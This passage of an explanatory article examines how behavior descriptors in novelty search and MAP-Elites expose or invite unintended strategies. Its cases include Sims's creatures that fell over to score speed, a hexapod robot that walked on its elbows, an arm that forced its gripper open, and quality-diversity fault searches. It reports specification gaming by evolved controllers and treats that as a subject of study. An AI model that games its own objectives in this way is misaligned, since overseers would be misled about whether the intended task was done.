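# Behavior descriptors in novelty search and MAP-Elites: how they expose, hide and invite exploits

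## Novelty search, MAP-Elites and the behavior descriptor

Novelty search and MAP-Elites are evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy, alter and select candidate solutions. Most evolutionary algorithms look for the one candidate that does a task best, but these two collect candidates that behave differently from one another. Roboticists use them, for example, to find many ways for the same machine to walk. Before running either algorithm, a designer has to define what counts as behaving differently by writing a behavior descriptor, a function that turns a candidate's behavior into a short list of numbers. (Older papers call it a "behavior characterization".) Candidates with nearly the same numbers count as alike, even if a person watching them would see different strategies.

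Evolutionary algorithms are known for solving tasks in ways nobody intended. The usual cause is the fitness function, the formula that scores how well a candidate does the task, because it is easy to write one that gives high scores to the wrong thing. A behavior descriptor is also a formula that someone wrote in place of a vaguer idea, so it may act as a second specification with its own loopholes. Experiments can partly settle whether it does, but the question is hard to understand without knowing how novelty search and MAP-Elites work.

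### Evolutionary search and deception

An evolutionary algorithm begins with a set of random candidates. Each has a genome, a stored description such as the connection weights of a small neural network that steers a robot. The program runs every candidate, usually in a simulator, and computes its fitness. It then picks parents, favoring those with higher fitness, and makes offspring by copying their genomes with small random changes (mutation) or by splicing two genomes together (crossover). The offspring are tested the same way, and the cycle repeats, with no step requiring an understanding of the task. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, whether in a computer or outside one.

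The cycle works well when small improvements add up. It stalls when reaching a solution requires going through candidates that score worse, because selection discards them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such tasks deceptive, which here means that the fitness function leads the search the wrong way and doesn't imply deceit. They compare these tasks to a Chinese finger trap, which you can't escape by pulling your fingers apart. You have to push them together first, even though that seems like a step backward.

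Their test case was a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends. Fitness was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when its time ran out. A robot that drives into a dead end close to the goal, but separated from it by a wall, therefore scores well, while one that has started on the long way round scores badly and leaves few or no offspring. On the harder of two mazes, only 3 of 40 runs with selection by fitness produced a robot that reached the goal, compared with 4 with random selection.

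### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to leave fitness out of selection. Stanley had come to the idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing which ones reproduce. Lehman and colleagues recount that he was working from an image of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. Following this experience, novelty search selects whatever differs most from what has already been found.

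To apply that rule a program needs distances between behaviors, and the descriptor supplies them. In the notation of *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), the descriptor is a function φ that assigns each genome *x* a point φ(*x*) in a behavior space, typically a space of *M* real numbers. For the maze robot *M* was 2, since Lehman and Stanley recorded only the coordinates at which it came to rest. The novelty score of a candidate is its mean distance to its nearest neighbors in that space:

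$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(\mu_i)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the candidate, μ₁ is its nearest neighbor, μ₂ the next nearest and so on, *k* is the number of neighbors counted, and dist is a distance between descriptor values, usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If *k* is 3 and the nearest earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 10 units away, the score is 5. A robot that stops where many others have stopped gets a score near zero. Designers choose *k* by trial and error. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) used 20, and *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), which applies the same score to simulated ecosystems, uses 8.

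The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. Without this record of past behaviors, the search can leave one region of behavior space for another, then return once the first is empty again. Mouret and Clune (2015) call this cycling in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. An incomplete archive can be enough. When Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

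With the unlimited archive, novelty search had solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average. The goal played no part in selection; the program checked whether a robot had reached it only to know when to stop. The search that followed distance to the goal succeeded in just 3 of 40 runs, but Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to mislead that kind of search, so it was a favorable case for novelty search. On the easier maze both methods succeeded every time, and novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for tasks with a deceptive fitness function, an intuitive descriptor, and limits on what a candidate can do.

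Those limits explain why a search without a target can find useful behaviors. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. The early candidates fall over, and at first a new way of falling earns a high novelty score. But there are only so many ways to fall. Once the archive holds them, a candidate has to stay upright for a while to count as novel, and later it has to travel some distance.

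### MAP-Elites

If the descriptor is a robot's final position, novelty search gives the same score to a robot that takes an efficient route there and one that reaches it by accident. Quality-diversity algorithms also reward fitness, but candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. Mouret and Clune, borrowing a comparison from Lehman and Stanley, explain that a single race between butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers would not find the fastest of each.

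MAP-Elites, the best known of these algorithms, does this with a grid. The designer supplies a fitness function and a descriptor, then cuts each dimension of behavior space into intervals, so that the space falls into cells. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, use a grid of 50 by 50 for a simulated runner with a front and a back foot. The descriptor is the share of time each foot touches the ground, which makes 2,500 cells, each of them two percentage points wide in either direction. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates and then repeats a short loop:

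1. Pick a stored solution at random, with the same chance for every filled cell.
2. Copy its genome and mutate the copy.
3. Run the offspring.
4. Compute its fitness and its descriptor from that run.
5. Look up the cell that the descriptor points to. If the cell is empty, store the offspring there. If it has an occupant, replace the occupant only if the offspring is fitter; otherwise discard the offspring.

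Suppose a fast runner has its front foot on the ground 61% of the time, and a mutation produces an offspring that runs half as fast and has its front foot down 75% of the time. An algorithm that selected for speed alone would probably drop the offspring. MAP-Elites keeps the parent and assigns the offspring to a different cell. If that cell holds nothing faster, the offspring stays and can reproduce.

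Slow or clumsy solutions that survive in this way can be ancestors of good ones. Mouret and Clune traced the descent of four solutions in a pattern-recognition task for small neural networks and found that the lineages had taken long paths across the grid. On that task, MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an algorithm that selected for performance alone. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft. They suspect the advantage came from deception in the task, so it may not carry over to problems without deception.

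Researchers usually judge a finished archive by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. It can fall short of 100% for innocent reasons, because physics may rule out some combinations (a very tall robot that weighs almost nothing, say), and Mouret and Clune accordingly count only the cells that it is possible to fill. The QD-score adds up quality over the whole grid:

$$\text{QD-score}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}Q_i$$

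where *t* is the number of cells and *Q*ᵢ is the highest fitness found in cell *i*, or zero if the cell is empty. Fitness must not be negative for this to work, since otherwise a poor solution in an empty cell would lower the total.

Coverage and QD-score can differ a good deal. In one of Pugh and colleagues' mazes, the descriptor recorded which of four compass directions the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, and since the top fitness in each is 1,000, the maximum QD-score is 1,024,000. Most runs of MAP-Elites with this descriptor scored above 950,000. One run filled every cell but scored only 421,000, because many of its cells held robots that had faced the required directions while driving around inside a dead end. Full coverage means that every combination of directions turned up, even if the robots did nothing worthwhile to produce some of them.

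### Descriptors in practice

Most descriptors in these experiments are crude. For maze robots, the standard one is the final position, given as two coordinates. For walking robots, it is the share of time each foot spends on the ground, which gives two numbers for the runner above and six for a six-legged robot that produced some of the field's best-known surprises. For a robot arm, it is often an object's final location. Lehman and colleagues describe a project that used MAP-Elites to control an arm beside a small box on a table. The aim was to collect controllers that moved the box to as many different locations as possible.

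A descriptor can also measure properties of the candidate itself. Mouret and Clune suggest height, weight and energy use per meter for robot bodies, and aggressiveness of play for chess programs. A task seldom has one obvious descriptor. Bendib and colleagues use four for a simulated arm that handles a cube: the cube's position on the surface, its position along one axis together with its height, the angle and width of the grip, and the angles of two joints in the arm. Each would group the same recorded movements differently. A designer who picks the cube's position will get an archive of movements that take the cube to different places, perhaps all with the same grip.

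Any of these lists leaves out nearly everything that happened. A maze robot's final position doesn't record its route, which Lehman and Stanley left out deliberately because they considered only the arrival important. The omission also makes the search manageable. The number of possible genomes is unlimited, but a walled maze has limited space, so a vast number of different controllers end at each spot. Lehman and Stanley also warn that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, has to fit the task and capture the differences in behavior that one hopes to detect.

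### Specification gaming, exploits and unintended strategies

A specification is a written measure or rule that stands in for what a designer wants, such as a formula for speed when the designer wants a robot that walks well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The paper counts the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the main reward, so a fault in a simulator can also be a fault in the specification.

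The classic example in evolutionary search comes from Karl Sims, who in the early 1990s evolved the bodies and control networks of simulated creatures made of blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted creatures that could move over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Tall, rigid creatures evolved instead, and they turned their height into speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to keep moving a little longer. Sims had to change the test so that each creature used up its stored energy before the measurement began.

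In the maze, a robot at the goal had the highest possible fitness, but the goal was hard to reach by following the score. Sims's formula had a different fault. It gave high scores to falling, which he did not want, so a better search would only have found better ways to fall. Novelty search was designed to address deception, the problem in the maze, and does not correct a formula that measures the wrong thing.

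An unintended strategy is any way of solving the task that the designer did not foresee, and it may be welcome. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The experimenters expected even the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty, but in one run an organism evolved that counted its steps and stopped at the end of the trail. An exploit is an unintended strategy that scores well while defeating the purpose of the measure, as the falling creatures did. Whether a strategy is an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, which the program does not contain. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to draw the line, and they place surprising solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable.

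Here, "gaming" and "exploit" mean only that selection favored a solution Sims had not intended. The words suggest that someone read the rule and decided to get around it, but evolution has no foresight or intentions. Random changes to a few blocks can easily produce a tall, stiff body, whereas walking requires several limbs and a network that coordinates their movements. Sims's formula gave tall bodies high speeds when they toppled, so selection copied them.

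## What the descriptor decides in selection, and in what sense it is a specification

Sims's falling creatures had a single cause, because average ground speed alone determined which bodies reproduced. Quality-diversity algorithms use two functions. Lim, Grillotti and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism*, define the problem with a fitness function *f* and a descriptor *d*, both applied to a solution θ. For every point *c* that some solution can reach, the algorithm should find

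$$\theta^{*}_{c}=\underset{\theta\,:\,d(\theta)=c}{\arg\max}\; f(\theta)$$

which means the fittest of all the solutions whose descriptor value is *c*. (In practice cells replace single points, since a continuous space has infinitely many points.) Selection uses the two functions for different purposes.

### What each function does

Novelty search has no *f*, so selection depends only on descriptor values, and a detail that the descriptor omits has no effect on which candidates reproduce. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search favors neither a maze robot that never leaves the start nor one that reaches the goal, though the two look very different. They also tried the method on a simulated two-legged robot. Their descriptor was the position of the robot's center of mass, sampled once a second for 15 seconds, and a fall could receive as high a novelty score as a good walk.

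MAP-Elites uses fitness only to choose between solutions that land in the same cell, and the descriptor determines which solutions do. In Mouret and Clune's pseudocode, an offspring enters an empty cell regardless of its fitness. A robot that barely moves can therefore take an empty cell, and it then has the same chance of becoming a parent as the fastest robot in the archive.

It follows that fitness in MAP-Elites can't express a preference for one cell over another. Suppose a designer adds a bonus *g* that is the same for every solution in a cell but differs from cell to cell. The test for replacing an occupant *x* with an offspring *x*′ becomes

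$$f(x')+g(\text{cell})>f(x)+g(\text{cell})$$

and the bonus cancels. Whatever values *g* takes, a run with the same random choices ends with the same archive. A designer who wants more robots from one corner of the grid has to redraw the grid or change the rule for picking parents.

Because of this division, the descriptor can specify part of the task. In one of Lim and colleagues' experiments, the aim was for a simulated four-legged robot to move efficiently in every direction. Fitness rewarded survival and penalized joint torque, but it did not reward movement. The requirement to travel came entirely from the descriptor, which was the robot's final position. In their other walking tasks, fitness included forward speed, so the requirement to travel came from the fitness function. The descriptor recorded how long each foot touched the ground and served only to produce different gaits.

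Archives are usually scored by coverage, which depends only on *d*, and by QD-score, which depends on both *d* and *f*. Coverage depends only on *d* because *d* alone assigns candidates to cells. In the QD-score, each term *Q*ᵢ is the highest *f* among the candidates that *d* assigns to cell *i*. Rescoring the same candidates with a different fitness function would therefore change the QD-score but not the coverage. During a run, however, fitness affects coverage indirectly, because it determines which candidate stays in a cell and has offspring.

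Changing the descriptor or the cell boundaries can change both numbers. If every solution had a fitness of 100, a full 40 by 40 grid would have a QD-score of 160,000, and a full 100 by 100 grid would have one million. Lim and colleagues use both sizes, for different tasks. A designer can raise the QD-score just by using smaller cells, provided the search can fill the extra ones, so scores from different descriptors or grids aren't directly comparable.

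### An example with four walkers

An invented example shows how much can depend on the descriptor. Four simulated robots each had one run. A, B and C walked, and X slid on its back. The table gives the distance each covered, the share of time it spent upright, and its novelty score with *k* = 2 under two descriptors.

| Robot | Distance | Time upright | Novelty by distance | Novelty by time upright |
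|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 m | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 2.2 m | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.8 m | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| X | 2.0 m | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The robots and their runs are the same in both columns. With distance as the descriptor, X's nearest neighbor is A, 0 m away, and its next nearest is B or C, 0.2 m away. The mean is 0.1, which ties X with A for the lowest score, so novelty search would tend to drop the one robot that moves in a different way. With time upright as the descriptor, X is 0.8 from every other robot, while each walker has two neighbors at distance zero, so only X has a nonzero score.

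If the designer uses both measurements, the scores still depend on how the designer combines them. With distance recorded in meters and the points compared by straight-line distance, X scores 0.81 and the walkers score between 0.2 and 0.3. With distance recorded in centimeters, B and C score about 20 and A and X about 10.4, so X is back near the bottom. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) defines behavioral distance as the average of a separate distance for each feature, and the designer has to choose each of those distances too.

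MAP-Elites produces a similar split. Let fitness be distance traveled, and let each descriptor have two cells. If the descriptor is time upright, divided at 0.5, B wins the upright cell and X is alone in the other, so the archive contains B and X. If the descriptor is distance, divided at 1.9 m, C is alone in the lower cell and B beats A and X in the upper one, so the archive contains B and C. Both archives have full coverage, and their QD-scores are almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.0, but someone who saw only the second archive would not learn that a robot could slide.

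X is a useful discovery if any way of crossing the floor will do, but an exploit if the robot is supposed to walk.

### The case for calling it a second specification

A descriptor that affects selection seems to count as a specification under Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition. A stronger claim is that a descriptor can fail in the same way as a fitness function. It is a written stand-in for something vaguer ("interestingly different"), and selection favors candidates that score well on it, which can include ones that lack what the designer wanted. This argument combines statements from several papers, and no single author makes it in full.

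Few dispute that the descriptor is a stand-in. Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, meaning intermediate candidates that lead to a solution even if they look nothing like it. In slides from a 2014 workshop, posted on the Santa Fe Institute's website, Stanley describes novelty as "still based on information, just different information". The descriptor supplies that information, and people usually write it by hand. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) reports that in the vast majority of the literature, researchers choose the descriptor carefully for each task. It calls the choice crucial because the descriptor both measures novelty and drives exploration. The abstract of *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* refers to "specifying" a descriptor, although that wording is only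 weak evidence that a descriptor is a specification.

A candidate could satisfy a descriptor without serving its purpose. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that a behavior space has to be aligned with what people expect of the robot. In a maze, a robot's final position is an indirect sign of how well it navigates. Its final orientation isn't, because a robot could reach every possible orientation by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze. This is a thought experiment, but the maze robots that filled cells by driving around inside a dead end had a similar fault.

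The most direct published support comes from people who invented these algorithms. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), whose coauthors include Stanley and Clune, states that optimizing a predefined measure of novelty or diversity often yields output that conforms to the measure and misses the goal. It cites many papers for this claim, including the original ones on novelty search and MAP-Elites. It also invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and gives the example of an agent that produces many superficially different but trivial solutions. The passage reviews earlier work and introduces the paper's own alternative, which uses a language model to judge what is interesting. It gives no figures for how often the failure occurs, so it is better evidence of what experienced researchers believe than of how serious the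 problem is.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) provide terms for the same worry in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They discuss open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things instead of converging on one answer, and they count novelty search as an example. An experimenter has an "ideal objective", the outcome they have in mind, and writes "explicit incentives", the pressures that drive selection. A specification problem occurs when optimizing the incentives produces something other than the ideal. In ordinary optimization the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal, such as accuracy for someone who wants an accurate classifier, whereas in open-ended search it is often a "speculative hypothesis" about which forces will lead to good results.

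Ecoffet and colleagues don't apply this scheme to descriptors, but it extends to them easily. In novelty search, the explicit incentive is distance from earlier descriptor values, and the designer's choice of descriptor is a guess about which differences will prove useful. A descriptor is therefore harder to check than a fitness function. Anyone can ask whether "distance to the goal" matches the wish to reach the goal, but it's much less clear how to tell in advance whether varied final positions will lead a robot out of a dead end.

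Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that to choose a good descriptor, a designer has to know which features of behavior affect fitness, but not how they affect it. For example, a designer of walking robots might suspect that time spent upright affects the distance covered without knowing whether more of it helps. This takes less knowledge than fitness shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps and so requires the designer to know what those steps are.

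In a later analysis, Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that a descriptor would ideally treat two genomes as alike when their descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness. Nobody can compute those chances on a realistic problem, and anyone who knew them would already have solved the problem. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult as the original task. They find this ironic, because novelty search tries to operate independently of fitness but relies on prior knowledge closely connected to it. If they are right, a descriptor contains some of the designer's possibly mistaken beliefs about what success requires.

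### Replies

A descriptor places outcomes in a behavior space without ranking them as a fitness function does. Being upright 90% of the time and being upright 10% of the time are different points in that space, and neither is better. *Quality Diversity* states explicitly that the whole family of algorithms assumes all parts of behavior space are equally important. It also notes that using novelty search means giving up the ability to say in advance what is good and bad.

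Lehman and Stanley's two-legged robot shows why the difference can be useful. Their descriptor included the robot's position at every second, since timing is essential to walking. They could not have put this information into the fitness function without favoring a certain style of walking. In the descriptor, it only served to distinguish styles, and novelty search was still "entirely agnostic about what is good or bad". Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters when selection was by distance.

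But this neutrality applies only to the dimensions the designer included. With distance as the descriptor, the four-walker example treats all distances alike and gives no credit for a new way of moving. Neutrality also gives the designer no way to rule anything out. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test for future algorithms in which MAP-Elites would have to find good solutions for a list of wanted cells without ever discovering high-scoring ones for a list of unwanted cells. In their simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many different behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Ordinary novelty search cannot take either list into account.

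Another reply is that novelty search has no target to get wrong. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, describe an objective as a point or set of points that a search tries to reach, and argue that natural evolution has none. Novelty search rewards a behavior less as others adopt it. Suppose a second slider, also upright 10% of the time, joins the four robots. X's two nearest neighbors are now at distances 0 and 0.8, so its novelty falls to 0.4. A third such slider would bring it to zero. Sims's formula, by contrast, gave a falling creature the same credit no matter how many others had fallen before it.

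This works only if a region of behavior space can fill up. Doncieux and colleagues say novelty search tends toward a uniform sampling of the space, which helps if nobody knows which part will be useful but wastes effort if large parts are worthless. The reply also fits MAP-Elites less well. MAP-Elites has no preferred cell, but Lim and colleagues state its aim as maximizing the QD-score, and a full grid with the fittest possible solution in each cell is a definite target.

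When someone optimizes a fitness function, a strategy they didn't foresee is often a sign of a mistake, but people run novelty search partly to find such strategies. Ecoffet and colleagues point to biological evolution, where the pressure to survive and reproduce doesn't specify intelligence, yet it produced humans, who can now pursue goals other than reproduction. They suggest that it may even be desirable for the products of an open-ended search to go beyond the incentives that produced them. A gap between the incentive and the outcome therefore doesn't by itself show that something has failed.

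The same paper says this freedom makes control difficult. It compares the experimenter to a regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but has only indirect influence on what people make. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) similarly argues that newer open-ended systems are hard to steer toward reliably valuable or safe results because they don't optimize a fixed, explicit objective. If that is correct, the absence of a target removes one way for a specification to fail but leaves the designer with less control over the outcome.

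Another reply is that a bad fitness function misdirects the whole search, while a bad descriptor in MAP-Elites may only reduce variety, because the algorithm still keeps the fittest solution in each cell. This is an inference from how MAP-Elites works, not a claim from one of these papers. In the four-walker example, the archive divided by distance lost X but kept B, the robot that went farthest. *Quality Diversity* offers some support, noting that most published applications use descriptors that don't lead toward quality, such as the number of legs on a simulated creature, and have succeeded by relying on fitness to improve the result. However, it also warns that on sufficiently deceptive tasks some descriptors can prevent a search from finding the best solutions. The reply has little force for pure novelty search, which has no fitness function to compensate for a poor descriptor.

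### The descriptor as a measuring instrument

A view between these two is that the descriptor is more like a measuring instrument than a statement of what the designer wants. This comparison fits Mouret and Clune's account of MAP-Elites, though they don't make it themselves. They call MAP-Elites an "illumination algorithm" because it shows how good a solution can be at each point in a space the user has chosen. On this view, a descriptor can be too coarse or measure the wrong quantity without expressing a wrong goal.

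Their simulated soft robots are a good example. Clune and other colleagues had earlier evolved such robots from small cubes of four materials, one of them stiff like bone. They had tried many settings to get evolution to use more of the stiff material, but it rarely did. They could have added a reward for it to the fitness function, but evolution might have used far too much, and nobody knew how much to ask for.

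Mouret and Clune instead used the share of bone and the share of filled space as the two dimensions of the descriptor, with distance covered as fitness. The archive then held the fastest robot found at each combination. Among robots that filled about three-quarters of the space, one with roughly 10% bone moved on two flexible legs and resembled a rabbit. As the share of bone rose, the robots became slower and eventually resembled turtles with massive shells. Using the share of bone as a descriptor without rewarding it produced a chart of how speed fell as bone increased, which a reward for bone would not have given.

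Unlike an ordinary measuring instrument, a descriptor can also affect what exists to be measured. Mouret and Clune's experiment with small neural networks separates these two roles. They described each network by its total connection cost and its modularity, the degree to which it divides into separate clusters. For two of the comparison methods, ordinary selection for performance and random sampling, they recorded every network a run produced and sorted them into cells afterward, so the descriptor served only to measure. In MAP-Elites, the same two numbers also affected which networks survived, and over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled significantly more cells.

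Sorting a finished collection with a poor descriptor does little harm, because someone can sort it again with a better one. During a search, however, the descriptor affects which solutions have descendants, and no later sorting can recover a strategy that never evolved. A descriptor is therefore most convincing as an instrument when it is used to examine results, and as a specification when it also controls selection, as it normally does in MAP-Elites.

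The weight the specification view deserves then depends on three factual questions. Does the choice of descriptor change which unintended strategies people see? Can solutions score as novel or fill cells in ways that defeat the purpose of seeking variety, and does selection favor them when they do? And do most reasonable descriptors lead a search to similar results in practice?

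## How a descriptor exposes an unintended strategy

Some of the best-known surprises in quality-diversity research came to light because MAP-Elites filled a cell that the researchers expected to stay empty. This happens when a mutation produces a candidate that does the task in an unforeseen way, which gives it a descriptor value that ordinary solutions can't reach. MAP-Elites keeps the candidate, even if it is slower or clumsier than every other solution in the archive, because no ordinary solution competes for its cell. A person reading the archive then notices the filled cell and replays the run to see what the candidate does.

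The program can produce and store a candidate in a cell that physics ought to rule out, but only a person can find it odd. The archive doesn't distinguish that cell from any other, so the reader needs a prior belief about which cells a solution could fill. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Someone with no expectations would see only another filled cell and might never replay the run.

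### The robot that walked on its elbows

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury such as a broken leg. They used MAP-Elites to collect thousands of gaits in simulation beforehand. A damaged robot would try a promising gait from the collection, measure its speed, revise its predictions for similar gaits and try again. It usually found a gait that worked in about a minute. Since nobody could know which leg would break, the collection had to contain gaits that use the legs in very different ways.

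Each controller consisted of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joint movements. With 21 possible values for each number, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ controllers. Fitness was the distance the simulated robot moved in a given direction in five seconds. The descriptor had six dimensions, one for each foot. Every 30 milliseconds the program checked whether the foot was touching the ground, and it averaged the results:

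$$d_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_i(t)$$

where *C*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if foot *i* touches the ground at check *t* and 0 if it doesn't, and *T* is the number of checks. A foot that was down at half of the checks has a value of 0.5. The program then assigned each average to one of five levels (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 20 million simulated trials, a typical run had filled 12,968 of them, or 83%.

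One cell was for gaits in which all six feet had a contact level of zero. The team expected it to be one of the empty ones, since a robot that never puts a foot down shouldn't be able to walk. In their *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, they recall thinking that evolution "of course would not be able to solve the 0% case". But the cell was filled, and according to Lehman and colleagues, the puzzled researchers watched the video and saw a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air.

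The gait qualified for the cell partly because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, so any contact before the robot had turned over didn't count. The team excluded this period so that the descriptor would reflect the settled gait and not the starting position. The exclusion helped an unintended strategy to qualify, whereas Sims had also excluded the start of each run but used this to remove one, in which creatures gained speed by falling over.

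Cully and colleagues describe the descriptor as the share of time each leg spends in contact with the ground. An elbow is part of a leg, so read literally, that description would keep the gait out of the zero cell. The gait ended up there because the descriptor measured contact by the feet, as Lehman and colleagues describe it. Nobody had needed to distinguish legs from feet while picturing only upright robots.

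Lehman and colleagues list the gait under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions" rather than with the misspecified fitness functions or the software bugs. That seems right, because the robot does move forward, and the archive is meant for robots with damaged legs, which could use a gait that needs no feet. The gait might be less useful outside the simulator. The physical robot estimates its speed with a camera on top, and when damage made the robot flip over, the camera readings sometimes showed that it had traveled several meters backward or forward. The team set such readings to zero, so the adaptation step treated those gaits as poor.

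The case gives some support to the view that a descriptor is a second specification. Lehman and colleagues describe the robot's task as walking fast without its feet touching the ground. That task followed from the choice of six dimensions with five levels each, and no one had written it down. The choice created 15,625 tasks of the same form, and a designer can think through only a few of them. In the zero cell, the robot did what the task literally required in a way the team hadn't imagined.

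It was also unusually easy to see that a robot walking upright shouldn't fill the zero cell. Another 24 cells are for gaits in which only one foot ever touches the ground, and a six-legged robot could hardly fill those by walking upright either. In most of the grid, a filled cell doesn't suggest an unintended strategy. Suppose a robot dragged itself along on two elbows and used its other four legs normally. It would have zero contact for two feet and ordinary levels for the rest, the same as a robot that held two legs in the air. MAP-Elites would keep it if it was the fastest in its cell, but its place in the archive would give nobody a reason to watch the video. The same team also tried descriptors such as the share of energy each leg used, which would have had no "impossible" cell for a robot without its feet on the ground.

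### The arm that forced its own gripper open

In the experiment with a robot arm and a small box that Lehman and colleagues recount, Ecarlat and colleagues used the box's final position as the descriptor. With a working gripper, MAP-Elites found controllers that grasped the box and even some that launched it into a basket in front of the robot. For a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily to only a limited set of positions.

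MAP-Elites found another way to pick up the box. The arm starts with its gripper closed and pushes the box toward its own base. It brings the gripper in close, then sweeps it quickly across the table into the box. The collision forces the fingers apart, and they then hold the box firmly. The arm can then carry the box to a broad range of positions, much as it could before the gripper was disabled.

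The descriptor contained nothing about the gripper, so it could expose the strategy only when the box ended up in places that pushing could not explain. This is weaker evidence than the zero cell gave. The researchers expected a limited range of positions, but it would be hard to define exactly where a closed gripper can push a box. A forced grasp that left the box near the middle of the table would have looked like a push.

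Lehman and colleagues put this case under "Unintended Debugging", alongside faults in simulators and games, and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent. The result is a success if the goal was only to move the box, but an exploit if the goal was to learn what an arm can do without a gripper, because the arm could still use its gripper. The researchers also learned from it that they hadn't fully disabled the gripper.

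In both cases the descriptor showed that something unexpected had happened but gave little idea of what. People learned by watching that the six zeros came from a robot on its back and the pair of coordinates from a forced grasp.

### What a search on fitness alone would have shown

If Cully and colleagues had selected only for distance, they would have ended up with the fastest gait or a group of close variants. The fastest gait in a typical archive moved at 0.40 meters per second, while the average over all filled cells was 0.22, so such a search would have discarded most of the archive. Elbow walking would have survived only if it had been among the fastest gaits. Otherwise, the search might have found it and then dropped it without leaving a record.

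If elbow walking had been the fastest gait, the team would have seen it without a descriptor, by watching the winner. Sims's falling creatures were found that way. A descriptor is therefore most useful when the unintended strategy is mediocre, since selection by fitness will already bring an exploit to the top if it beats every intended solution.

Whether a search on fitness alone would find the forced grasp depends on the box's target position. Such a search would need one chosen target and a score, such as the box's distance from it. If the arm could push the box there, the forced grasp would probably never appear. If the target was out of reach for pushing, the forced grasp might be the only solution, and a search could in principle find it. The score might also mislead the search, because the arm begins by pulling the box toward its base, which may be away from the target.

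An older experiment shows that selection by fitness alone can find an unintended strategy when the usual solution is unavailable. Lehman and colleagues report that Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm to a point in midair when they noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly toward distant targets. Instead, the evolved arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and repeated this until it reached the target. The researchers discovered the strategy without a descriptor, by looking at the behavior when the search took longer than they expected.

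### Searching for faults on purpose

Neither team chose its descriptor to find surprises, but testers now choose descriptors for that purpose. They usually leave a trained controller unchanged and search for situations in which it fails, using a descriptor to keep the failures different from one another. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes an earlier project that used MAP-Elites this way to find strategic weaknesses in an agent trained to play simulated football. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the approach to language models. However, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) cautions that coverage measures only the descriptor space its designers chose to audit.

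#### Different faults in the same controller

An early comparison with other testing methods came from Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by rewarding it for good outcomes. Mazouni and colleagues argued that testers shouldn't just count failures, because a thousand similar car crashes reveal less than a few different ones. They took three trained policies and searched for starting situations that made them fail:

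- In Lunar Lander, a policy has to set a spacecraft down safely. The search varied the force applied to the craft at the start, and a fault was a crash or a departure from the visible area.
- In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot crosses a course of steps, stumps and pits. The search varied the 15 obstacles, and a fault was any collision between the robot's body and the ground.
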